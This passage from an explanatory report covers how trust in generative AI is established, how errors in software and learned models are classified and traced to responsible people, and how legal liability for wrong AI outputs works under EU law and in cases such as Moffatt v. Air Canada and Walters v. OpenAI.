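In March and April 2026, Bosch and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields including telecommunications, defence, banking and government. The practitioners largely agreed that a trustworthy system does what it is supposed to do, does so consistently, and does nothing else. They differed on how to establish that a system with generative AI meets this standard.

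| Way of establishing trust | What people rely on | Example | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operational | Results measured in use | An airline crew-planning company keeps measuring outcomes | Feedback can come too late or not at all |
| Engineering | Staged tests, quality gates and risk analysis | A consultant breaks an underwater vehicle's mission into about 250 parts and validates each | The methods for AI are unfinished |
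| Statistical | An acceptable range of results, with monitoring for drift | A defence architect would let agents try again until a result is within the margin of error | Customers struggle to define the range |
| Containment | Restrictions around a model that nobody trusts | A government platform masks personal data before the model sees anything | The extra infrastructure is expensive |

Organisations often combine these approaches, and an incident with an underwater vehicle shows why. Engineers gave the $5 million vehicle more autonomy without repeating the controlled tests. After its third obstacle, it went off course and triggered its fail-safe. The earlier tests had covered only a less autonomous version, so the engineers had to rely on the fail-safe to contain the failure.

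The interviewees differed in how confident they were in their methods. The architect of driver-assistance systems said that, except for very limited uses, "we don't have trustworthiness at all, actually." He wants verification plans that collect evidence over the next four or five software releases, because no single release will provide enough.

Eighteen people chosen for their experience can't show how common each approach is or which works best. Bosch and colleagues hypothesise, for others to test, that the authority an organisation gives to AI has to match its assurance, oversight and other safeguards. By that reasoning, the office should demand much more evidence for an agent that edits claimants' records than for a model that drafts letters for a caseworker to sign.

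### What standards ask for

Testing standards can help the office collect evidence, but the office must still decide how many errors are too many. ISO/IEC's *Software and systems engineering — Software testing* (2020), also known as TR 29119-11, calls the oracle problem the main challenge in testing AI and explains why acceptance criteria are hard to set for systems that are complex, poorly specified or liable to give different outputs for the same input. The methods it covers include metamorphic testing and comparison with another version of the system. It is a technical report, so it offers testers guidance rather than a binding error limit.

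ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025), or TS 42119-2, does contain requirements. Testers identify a system's risks and choose tests to suit them. The specification covers tests of data quality, tests of models, and static testing of knowledge-based systems, which means examining the rules without running them. A companion part covers systems that generate text from prompts. Under this risk-based approach, the office would have to justify its 3 per cent limit by the harm that false flags and missed claims can do.

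Safety standards are more demanding. ISO 26262, which covers the electronics in road vehicles, grades hazards from A to D by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and whether a driver could control it. At level D, its target for random hardware failures is below 10<sup>−8</sup> per hour. For software, it calls for evidence of how developers specified, built and tested the program, rather than setting a failure rate. At level D, this includes a strong recommendation for tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

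Such a test reveals little about a neural network, whose behaviour depends on trained weights rather than hand-written conditions. Shaw cites the safety engineer Philip Koopman, who argues that machine learning, because it is probabilistic, breaks the usual sequence of rigorous checks from requirements to finished system. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends road-vehicle safety to AI. The driver-assistance architect in the interviews helps develop it and thinks the methods are several steps behind the products.

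In aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the entire life of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 10<sup>8</sup> to 10<sup>9</sup> flights of about 90 minutes, so the limit is about 10<sup>−9</sup> failures per hour. Engineers don't have to demonstrate that the aircraft fully meets this limit before the first flight. For the first year, with few aircraft in service, they might need confidence that no such failure will occur in only 100,000 hours. If they understand the design well enough to forecast ten times their test hours, 10,000 hours of testing without a failure can provide that confidence. Experience from the first year then supports confidence in the next, when more aircraft are flying.

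Learned systems rarely allow such a forecast. F3269-17, a guideline for unmanned aircraft, endorses surrounding complex components with conventionally engineered monitors. For example, AI could fly an aircraft within a permitted area while an ordinary navigation system checks the aircraft's position and an ordinary guidance system takes over if it crosses the boundary. The acceptance criterion then applies to the boundary and the monitor, so nobody has to quantify the AI's accuracy. This works only if staying inside the boundary is enough for safety, which is not true of the office's limits on payments.

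### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy levels and the relevant metrics. The article gives no percentage, and the appropriate level depends partly on the system's intended purpose.

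Because the article uses the plural "metrics", it can cover systems with no single accuracy figure. For the classifier, the provider (the party that develops and supplies it) could declare its sensitivity and specificity, along with the population on which they were measured. For the letters, the provider could declare the rubric, how graders chose their sample, and the share of letters that misstate the decision. A provider could also choose flattering metrics, so a regulator would need to examine the choice of metric as well as the score.

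The European Commission's *AI Act* classifies certain systems that give access to essential public services as high-risk. If the invented office were in the EU, its classifier would probably be high-risk. The entitlement program might not be, because the Act's recitals exclude systems that only execute rules written entirely by people. Article 15 might therefore not apply to a scheme like Robodebt, although other law would.

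None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, amended the Act, partly because the technical standards were late. As the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains, the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 15. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

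| High-risk systems | Rules apply from |
| --- | --- |
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as deciding access to public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products already regulated under the laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has formally recognised, is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, which Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists as EN 18286:2026. A quality management standard governs how an organisation works and doesn't specify how accurate a classifier must be.

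The accuracy standard, prEN 18229-4, is still in development, and Germany's standards body, DIN, opened its project for it only on 4 August 2026 (*AI trustworthiness framework*). To save time, CEN and CENELEC have allowed some AI standards to skip the final formal vote if the preceding consultation is favourable. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the two bodies then leave comments from the consultation for the next version, so a standard can be published with known objections unanswered.

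StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the accuracy draft as requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector. The draft is therefore unlikely to set a limit on how many honest claimants a benefits office may flag.

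## Tracing an error to the decision that caused it

Suppose the classifier at the invented benefits office flags a claimant and an officer stops her payment, but an investigator later finds that she reported her income correctly. Despite this wrong flag, the classifier is still within the office's limit if it misjudges no more than 3 claims in 100. Someone who regards the flag as the error will question the officer who acted on it and the people who built the classifier, while someone who regards a few wrong flags as normal will ask who set the limit and why.

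An error in the entitlement program can similarly come from the code or from the specification. If the program pays 451 where the specification requires 450, the programmer probably made an error. If it pays what the specification requires but the statute requires something else, the programmer did the job correctly and somebody else misread the law.

### Errors in ordinary software

In 1950 Alan Turing distinguished errors of functioning, in which a physical fault stops the machine from carrying out its program, from errors of conclusion, in which the machine carries out its program but doesn't achieve what people wanted. Fresco and Primiero developed this distinction into a fuller taxonomy in *Miscomputation* (2013), which describes a computer system at five levels: the function its designers intend, the design, the algorithm, the code and the physical execution.

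| Error | What goes wrong | Example in the entitlement program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistake | People misunderstand a requirement, or set requirements that contradict each other | One rule grants a claim that another refuses |
| Failure | One level does not satisfy the level above it | The design leaves out the rule on savings |
| Slip | Someone breaks the rules of the programming language | The code uses the claimant's income before giving it a value |
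| Operational malfunction | The hardware breaks down | A faulty memory chip flips one bit and turns 450 into 451 |

The levels are useful for tracing errors because different people often work on different levels. To find out why a claimant received 451, the office can compare the specification with the statute, the algorithm with the specification, and the code with the algorithm. It can also run the program on another machine. If that machine gives 450, the first machine's hardware is the likely cause.

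### Can software itself malfunction?

In *On malfunctioning software* (2014), Floridi, Fresco and Primiero argue that a copy of a program cannot malfunction the way other products can. They distinguish two kinds of malfunction. A product dysfunctions if it works less well or less reliably than others of its type, like an old windscreen wiper that leaves streaks. It misfunctions if it does its job but also has an avoidable harmful side effect, like a camera that takes good pictures but overheats and can burn the user.

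All copies of a program contain the same instructions, so no copy can perform worse than the others unless the hardware is at fault. If a programmer meant to multiply two numbers but wrote an instruction to add them, every copy will add them correctly. In 2008 an update to the online game EVE Online used the same file name as the operating system's start-up file, and several thousand computers would no longer start. Floridi and colleagues attribute this to the engineers' design, since every copy of the update had the same fault. They accept that a type of software can misfunction in a loose sense if a comparable program does the same job without the side effect, but they attribute that to design too.

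If they are right, "software error" is never a full explanation, because a designer or hardware always caused the error. But de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, object that this view makes engineers responsible for too much. It assumes that engineers completely control a machine through their software, and that the software is self-contained. In practice, software is too complex for any technique to find every fault, and many other people and programs help create and run it. It can therefore perform badly even if nobody made a design error and no hardware failed.

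*Miscomputation in software* (Petricek, 2017) describes a case that shows how hard it can be to blame one designer. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital removed some outdated code and reused its switch to activate a new routine. The firm installed the new version on every server but one. When it turned the switch on, the remaining server ran the old code and issued millions of erroneous trades. Knight Capital lost $440 million in less than 45 minutes. Reusing the switch was arguably a design error, but it would have done no harm if someone had updated the last server, and stopping the trading sooner would have reduced the loss.

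In *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, Dewhurst (2020) goes further than Floridi and colleagues by arguing that all supposed errors of computation are either hardware faults or errors by people. Suppose a component should switch on only when it receives two signals, but damage makes it switch on after one. Dewhurst would call the component broken but wouldn't say that it computes incorrectly, because it follows the rule set by its new structure. This view changes what people should call the error, but the office would still have to find out whether a part broke or a person made a mistake.

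A more serious problem is that these accounts rely heavily on the designer's intentions. Manganini (2025), in *Bias and Miscomputation*, discusses the philosopher Saul Kripke's argument that nobody can tell from a machine alone whether it is malfunctioning, because its designer might have wanted its wires to melt. By that standard, a phone that its manufacturer designed to wear out early, so that customers buy another, is working properly when it wears out, though its owner would probably disagree.

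### Errors in systems that learn

Learned models don't fit the taxonomy for ordinary software because they lack its top level. Buda and colleagues argue that a trained model has no functional specification of its own, since its function emerges from the training data. They therefore examine the model together with its training sample and its "training engine", the program and settings that produce the model from the sample. They distinguish three types of error:

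- Errors of design occur in the sample or the engine. For example, the office's sample might include no self-employed claimants, or a developer might forget a setting and get an unsuitable default.
- Errors of prediction occur when the model's answer differs from the true one.
- Errors of justification occur when the model has a bad basis for its answer, even if the answer is right.

Even without a functional specification, the model still has to meet the office's error limit.

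The same error can belong to two types. If the office uses its old classifier to label training data for a new one, a wrong flag is a prediction error in the old system and a design error in the new one. Anyone investigating the new classifier therefore has to check where its labels came from.

An error can also look like the work of someone who had nothing to do with it. In *Architectures of Error*, Chacón Sartori (2025) imagines a script that prepares training data for a language model and replaces a C++ command for displaying text with the Python equivalent. The model would then keep writing faulty C++. A reviewer might mistake this for a programmer's slip, but it would result from a decision made by whoever wrote the script.

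It can even be unclear whether there was an error at all. In January 2016, Google Translate began translating the Ukrainian word for Russia into Russian as "Mordor", the land of the villain in *The Lord of the Rings*. It had learned this from the language some Ukrainians used after Russia annexed Crimea. Petricek presents the case as a classroom debate. One pupil says this was not an error, because the program followed its learning algorithm. Others reply that people wanted an accurate translation. Another suggests that the input was bad if Google only removed some training text, but that the program contained a mistake if Google had to change the algorithm.

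How an error was repaired is useful evidence of who could have prevented it. If removing the text from the training data was enough, whoever selected that data could have prevented the error. A fellow pupil finds it strange to classify an error by what people did afterwards, and it does seem a poor definition.

### A right answer for a bad reason

Buda and colleagues' main example of an error of justification is a classifier trained to tell wolves from dogs. In its training photographs, wolves often stood in snow. Researchers used LIME, a technique that estimates which parts of an input influenced a model's answer, and found that the classifier relied on the background.

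A low error rate can hide this problem. Suppose a test set has 100 wolves, 95 of them in snow, and 100 dogs, 5 of them in snow. A program that calls every animal in snow a wolf and every other animal a dog gets 190 of the 200 right, or 95 per cent. In summer, with no snow, it would call every animal a dog and get half right.

The benefits classifier could learn a similar shortcut. Perhaps one branch investigated claims more thoroughly than the others and so recorded more misstated incomes. A classifier trained on those records might flag claims largely because they came from that branch. Some of the flags would be right, but the branch's thoroughness is no reason to suspect a particular claimant. A developer could check for this by changing only the branch listed on a set of claims and seeing which flags change.

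Whether this counts as an error depends on the criterion. By the statistical criterion, a shortcut that keeps the error rate below the limit is acceptable until conditions change. If the office must give claimants reasons, it has a stricter duty, because an officer can't properly justify a flag by citing the branch that received the claim. In that case, the first person to question is the developer who chose the inputs and the sample, even though the answer was right.

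### Are prediction errors inevitable?

Buda and colleagues say that prediction errors are inevitable in machine learning. Their first reason is the No Free Lunch theorem. As they state it, all supervised classification algorithms perform equally well on new inputs when their performance is averaged over all possible datasets.

Suppose a learning program sees the right decision for seven of the eight kinds of claimant in the rule-based example and has to predict the eighth. Whatever the seven decisions are, exactly two of the 256 possible rules fit them. One grants benefit to the eighth kind and the other refuses it, so any prediction is right under only one of them. Averaged over all 256 rules, every program is therefore right half the time.

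(Buda and colleagues say the same of recall, another name for sensitivity. That can't be right, because a classifier that flags everyone has a sensitivity of 100 per cent under any rule that makes at least one claim misstated.)

But the office has only one statute. If the statute favours people with low incomes, a program that assumes this could predict the eighth kind correctly every time. It would do worse under other rules, but those aren't law. The theorem shows that no method can be best for every possible problem and that a program needs some assumption to go beyond its examples, but it doesn't show that a particular model must make errors on a particular problem.

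Buda and colleagues' other argument, from the Bayes error, is better. Even the best model gets some claims wrong if claims with identical inputs have different right answers. This argument applies to a given problem, but only if the problem has such noise. Entitlement has no such noise if the law settles it from facts that are all on file.

An earlier decision can make errors unavoidable. If a payroll record would tell such claims apart, somebody decided not to use it. That may have been a sensible way to save money or protect privacy.

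### Errors by the users' standards

Buda and colleagues also define errors by what people require of a system. An output is then correct if it satisfies the requirements of designers, developers and users together, so the specification alone doesn't determine correctness. This definition adds two types of error. An implementation error occurs when the data, the training or the output carries out the designer's intentions badly. An instruction error occurs when the output conflicts with what the user asked for or knows.

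Buda and colleagues tested Microsoft's Bing Image Creator with short prompts. "A person holding a spoon" produced realistic pictures of varied people. "A person holding a knife" produced cartoonish male characters, one of them a tomato, and none held a knife. They count this as both an instruction error and an implementation error. Adding "in the kitchen" produced realistic people with knives. They suspect that safeguards against violent or biased images caused the odd results. If so, a decision by the developer caused the error, even though the user could have avoided it with a better prompt.

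Under this approach, the phone's early failure would be an error if its owner needed it to last. The approach is less helpful when people's requirements conflict. Manganini imagines a fault that keeps two traffic lights red at the same time for a few extra seconds, and pedestrians start using that time to cross. The designer could accept this new use and revise the specification. The benefits office can't always do the same. If a manager wants fewer payments and a claimant wants the sum she is entitled to, the office has to follow the statute, whether or not they agree.

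### Who could have prevented the error

The table applies these distinctions to the fictional office. Someone who could have prevented an error may not be to blame for it, because they may have lacked the time, the information or the authority.

| Error | Who could have prevented it | Record that would show it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rules count student loans as income, but the statute does not | Rule author | Each rule beside the passage of law it implements, with the name of whoever approved it |
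| The code departs from the rules | Programmer | The specification, the history of changes to the code and the test results |
| A label treats a gift as undeclared income | Labeller, or whoever wrote the labelling guidance | The label, who assigned it and the guidance at the time |
| The classifier relies on the branch that received the claim | Developer | A description of the training sample, and tests that change only the branch |
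| The classifier flags too many honest claimants | Whoever set the threshold | The costs and the number of false flags that this person expected |
| Managers move staff because of misleading groups of enquiries | Analyst | The purpose of the grouping, the alternatives tried and the stability results |
| The office uses the classifier for a benefit on which nobody tested it | Deployer | The provider's stated operating conditions and a log of the claims processed |
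| An officer stops a payment because of a flag alone | User | A log of what the officer saw and did |

Several rows can apply to one case. Suppose the honest claimant receives gifts from her mother, and the classifier flagged her because her score of 6 per cent was above the 5 per cent threshold. The office can find out which decisions mattered by changing one at a time. If it corrects the labels and retrains the classifier, she scores 3 per cent and is not flagged. If it raises the threshold to 25 per cent instead, she is not flagged either. With the original labels and threshold, an officer who made inquiries before acting would have left her payment alone.

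Any one of these changes would have protected her, but the decisions aren't equally bad. The threshold may have been reasonable given the costs. The labeller may have followed unclear guidance. The officer's decision to treat a reason to check a claim as a finding against the claimant seems the hardest to defend, unless managers had told officers to do so.

The office can do this analysis only if it kept the score, the threshold, the training data and the version of the classifier. If it saved only the word "flagged", it can question the officer but may never find out about the labels.

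### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that such an inquiry will always find someone to blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, notes that people traditionally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. This is fair if they can predict and control the machine. People don't usually blame a driver whose brakes fail without warning. Matthias argues that neither the manufacturer nor the operator of a learning machine can predict its behaviour, even in principle, so neither can fairly be blamed. He concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

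The argument is strongest for machines that keep learning while in use. The office's classifier stays the same between updates, so the office can test it before use. Even so, nobody can predict which claimants it will misjudge.

One reply is that people can foresee the rate of errors without foreseeing each one. The office knows its limit allows up to 1,200 misjudged claims a year. Accepting that limit is a decision, and whoever made it should be able to explain to a wrongly flagged claimant why the office considered the risk to her acceptable.

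Engineers know that petrol cars pollute, and they build them anyway. Floridi and colleagues don't call this pollution a malfunction as long as it is unavoidable, but they think it would become one once comparable clean cars were widely available. They don't discuss learning systems, but an error rate that was acceptable when the office bought its classifier may similarly become unacceptable when a better one costs no more. Someone is responsible for keeping the old classifier as well as for choosing it.

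Unpredictability can also be a reason to blame someone. An official who knows that nobody can predict what a system will do, and still lets it stop people's payments automatically, has taken a risk on their behalf. Matthias may be right that society won't give up learning machines, but a single office can refuse to use one for a given task, or require an officer to investigate before any payment stops.

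*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap isn't necessarily a problem. One reason to agree is that blame is only one form of responsibility. Officials can also have a duty to explain a decision to the person affected, account for it to the public, and prevent further errors. Even if nobody deserves blame for flagging the claimant, the office can restore her payment, tell her what happened, and correct the labels. Whether she could also win compensation is a legal question.

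These replies leave a smaller gap. An expected error rate covers only the conditions in which it was measured, and some failures are unlike anything in the test. Buda and colleagues mention a well-known experiment in which changes too small for people to see made a classifier confidently identify a photograph of a panda as a gibbon. It would have been unfair to blame a developer for missing this kind of failure before anyone knew about it, but developers have much less excuse now.

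A gap in responsibility can also arise because too many people were involved, even if the software doesn't learn. According to de Haas and Houkes, there is often no single clear answer to what failed, why, and who could have foreseen it. At the office, the labeller could blame the guidance, the developer could blame the labels, and the officer could blame the flag. The office can reduce this risk by making one person responsible for each system before it goes into use and giving that person the authority to switch it off.

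## Who is legally liable for a wrong output

The claimant whom the invented benefits office wrongly flagged can appeal to get her payment back. On appeal she usually has to show only that the decision was wrong under the statute, and it makes no difference how rarely the classifier errs. Compensation for the weeks without money is harder to get, because no general law requires anyone to pay simply because an AI system produced a wrong output. She would have to rely on an older type of claim. The details vary by country, but these are the main ones:

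| Basis of the claim | What the claimant has to show | How a low error rate helps the defendant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defective product | The product was less safe than people are entitled to expect and caused a type of harm that the law covers | It is evidence of safety, but no particular rate is enough |
| Lack of reasonable care | The defendant owed her a duty, took too little care and so caused her loss | It suggests that the defendant took care |
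| False statement about a person | The defendant told others something false that damages her reputation; US law usually also requires fault | It can help to disprove fault |
| Broken promise | The defendant promised her something and did not deliver it | It helps only if the promise was about a rate |
| Inaccurate personal data | An organisation holds or uses wrong data about her; for compensation, she must also have suffered harm | It does not affect her right to a correction |

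Reasonable care suits systems that sometimes err, because the test concerns what the defendant did. In 1947 the US judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. Someone is careless if they skip a precaution whose burden *B* is smaller than the probability *P* of harm times the loss *L*:

$$B < P \cdot L.$$

Suppose the office's 300 misleading letters cost claimants an average of 50 each. A script that catches 240 of them would prevent losses of 12,000. If the script costs 3,000 to run, an office that doesn't use it is careless by Hand's formula. If the office does use it, a claimant who receives one of the 60 misleading letters it misses may have no claim on this basis. Courts rarely do the actual arithmetic.

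Whether a wrong output breaches the contract depends on what the supplier promised. If it promised the office that the classifier would misjudge at most 3 per cent of claims, an error rate of 5 per cent is a breach, but a single wrong flag isn't. Normally only the office can sue for breach, because the claimant isn't a party to the contract.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data. A note in the claimant's file that she "misstated her income" is inaccurate, and she can demand a correction without proving that the office was careless. But a note that the classifier gave her a score of 6 per cent may be accurate, because it records the score she received. To get compensation, she must show that she suffered harm, and the office can then avoid liability only by proving that it was in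 no way responsible. The GDPR also restricts decisions made solely by automated means. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A flag that officers nearly always follow might also count.

### Defective software under the new EU rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. Under it, a manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product even if it took every possible care. It covers products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. (The original text had "after 9 December", which the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed to "after 8 December".)

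The Directive settles an old dispute by defining software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. AI providers count as manufacturers, and so do companies that put their own brand on someone else's system. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity.

Information, however, is not a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held under the old rules that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. If a chatbot gave the same advice, the injured user would presumably argue that the AI system was defective, while the provider would argue that the answer was only information, and the new rules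 don't clearly settle which argument would succeed.

The Directive also covers only certain types of harm, namely death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property, and destroyed or corrupted data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used for work. A family could claim if an agent wiped their photographs, unless they could restore them from a backup at no cost, but a company could not claim for wiped files. Lost money, discrimination and breaches of privacy don't count on their own, so the claimant who went without benefit for weeks has no claim under the Directive unless the experience caused her a medically recognised illness.

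A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, or that the law requires. This is a test of safety, so a classifier can be nearly useless without being defective. Several rules matter for systems that sometimes err:

- Courts must consider any ability to keep learning. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes, which closes much of the responsibility gap for harm of this kind.
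- A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.
- A better product on the market doesn't by itself make an older one defective.
- A court may find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. All copies of a software version are the same, so one successful claim could help many other users.

The Directive does not set an acceptable error rate. If a self-driving car hits a pedestrian in plain view, its manufacturer could point out that the cars have fewer accidents than human drivers, and the pedestrian could reply that people are entitled to expect a car to stop. A court could reasonably accept either argument, at least until higher courts rule on the question.

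### Evidence, presumptions and defences

An injured person rarely has access to training data or test results. Under the Directive, once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose the evidence it holds, but only as much as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the manufacturer to present technical evidence in an understandable form.

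She still has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but courts must presume some of this in certain situations:

| What the court presumes | When |
| --- | --- |
| A defect | The manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as ordered |
| A defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm |
| A defect | An obvious malfunction caused the harm, as when a glass bottle explodes in normal use |
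| The causal link | The product is defective, and the harm is typical of that defect |
| A defect, the causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult, for instance because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that what she has to prove is likely |

For the last presumption, she doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of them.

The presumption about causes matters most for systems that always make some errors. Suppose an insulin app gives 20 harmful doses per million, which a court accepts as safe enough, and a defective update raises the number to 30. If the update added errors without preventing any, the chance that it caused a particular patient's injury is one in three. If each injured patient had to prove that the defect was more likely than not the cause, all 30 would lose, including the 10 harmed by the update. With the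 presumption, all 30 might win, unless the manufacturer used the same figures to rebut it.

A manufacturer can defend itself by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. This defence fails if the defect came from software, updates or continued learning under the manufacturer's control, or from missing security updates. The manufacturer can also prove that legal requirements caused the defect, or that nobody could have discovered it with the most advanced knowledge available at the time, regardless of what the manufacturer itself knew. This last defence, known as the "development risk" defence, looks weak for facts invented by a language model, since developers know that models invent facts, even though nobody can predict each instance. It would have been stronger for the first developer whose image classifier mistook an altered picture of a panda for a gibbon.

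### Uneven adoption, and a directive that never came

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. In late summer, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of all 27 by the law firm Reed Smith, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

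Germany has since passed its law, according to a press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The Bundestag had scheduled the vote for 8 October, according to *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. A directive doesn't generally bind private companies until a national law implements it, so claimants in countries that miss the deadline may have to use the old rules. Judges must interpret those rules in line with the new ones as far as they can.

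National laws will also differ. Reed Smith notes that Finland excludes the development risk defence, while Germany keeps it for everything except genetic engineering products. Finland and Sweden propose wording that might make it easier to show that proof is too difficult, and courts may have to decide whether the Directive allows this.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have reduced the evidence that claimants need and let courts request evidence, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. It could also have helped with losses outside the Product Liability Directive, such as discrimination, where national law allows compensation for them. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* records that one of the Parliament's committees called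 the proposal premature and unnecessary. The Commission listed it for withdrawal in February 2025, and the formal notice appeared on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a European Parliament debate in October in which Socialists and Greens called for a new liability law, while the centre-right MEP Arba Kokalari said the AI Act already provided a full rulebook. The Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. The Product Liability Directive already treats the two alike if they cause the same injury. The stronger argument for a new law concerns people such as the benefits claimant, who lose money or opportunities but are not injured.

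### When a chatbot gives wrong information

The best-known ruling on a company's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to another page on the site, which said that the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for $1,630.36 and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the application.

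The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements: a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reasonable reliance and resulting loss. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another. It calculated that the flights should have cost $979.48 and awarded the difference from the price paid, $650.88, plus interest and fees.

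Although the test was reasonable care, the tribunal hardly discussed how careful Air Canada had been. The airline provided no information about how its chatbot worked or how often it was right. The tribunal inferred carelessness largely from the contradiction between the chatbot's answer and the airline's web page. Evidence of thorough testing might have made the case harder, but the decision leaves that question open and doesn't bind other courts.

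*Walters v. OpenAI*, decided in Georgia on 19 May 2025, went the other way. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling money. Riehl established within about 90 minutes that this was false. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) and the law professor Eric Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* set out the three grounds:

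1. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. He knew that ChatGPT sometimes made things up, and he had seen repeated warnings.
2. Walters had not shown fault. He offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently, and OpenAI's expert described its efforts to reduce errors as industry-leading.
3. Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damage, and he did not qualify for other kinds of damages.

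On the second ground, Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a system it knew would make false statements. The court replied that this would make any developer of a language model liable for every mistake, however careful the developer was. That is probably the ruling's most important point for systems that are expected to err. But Goldman thinks that such a weak case offers limited guidance, and he points out that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which courts judge it. The first ground also depended on Riehl's experience, and Walters would have had a much better case if a reader had believed the accusation and cancelled a contract with him.

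A Munich court took a stricter approach to AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows with its search results. The court treated the summaries as Google's own words and held the company liable for false claims in them, according to *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (Stanciuc, June 2026). This matters because a search company can usually point out that the pages it links to belong to other people. Google is challenging the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

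American courts haven't settled the question either. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that on 24 July 2026 Google lost its attempt to end a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements that he attributes to its AI. The ruling lets the case continue but doesn't decide whether Google is liable.

### Hiring and driving

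Courts have had more reason to examine the whole system in disputes over classifiers and driver-assistance systems. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. He claims that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. In July 2024 the court let him sue Workday itself, on the theory that employers had made it their agent by delegating part of their hiring to it. In May 2025 it allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim.

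Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. The main legal theory is disparate impact, which means that a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group, even if nobody intended it to. If software passes 30 of every 100 younger applicants but only 15 of every 100 comparable older ones, the difference is evidence of disparate impact, even if no individual rejection was wrong. Employers can still defend a practice if they have a good enough reason for it. An overall accuracy figure would be little help to Workday, because it can hide the difference between groups.

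In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash in 2019. The driver was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo. Tesla blamed the driver, who had kept his foot on the accelerator, and the jury found him two-thirds responsible. The jury also considered whether the design was defective and whether Tesla had warned drivers adequately. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla contested the verdict. The result suggests that an expected human mistake doesn't necessarily excuse a manufacturer whose design makes that mistake more likely or more dangerous.

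### Duties of providers and deployers

The EU's AI Act divides duties between the provider of a system and the deployer, which uses it. For a high-risk system such as the fictional office's classifier, the main duties are:

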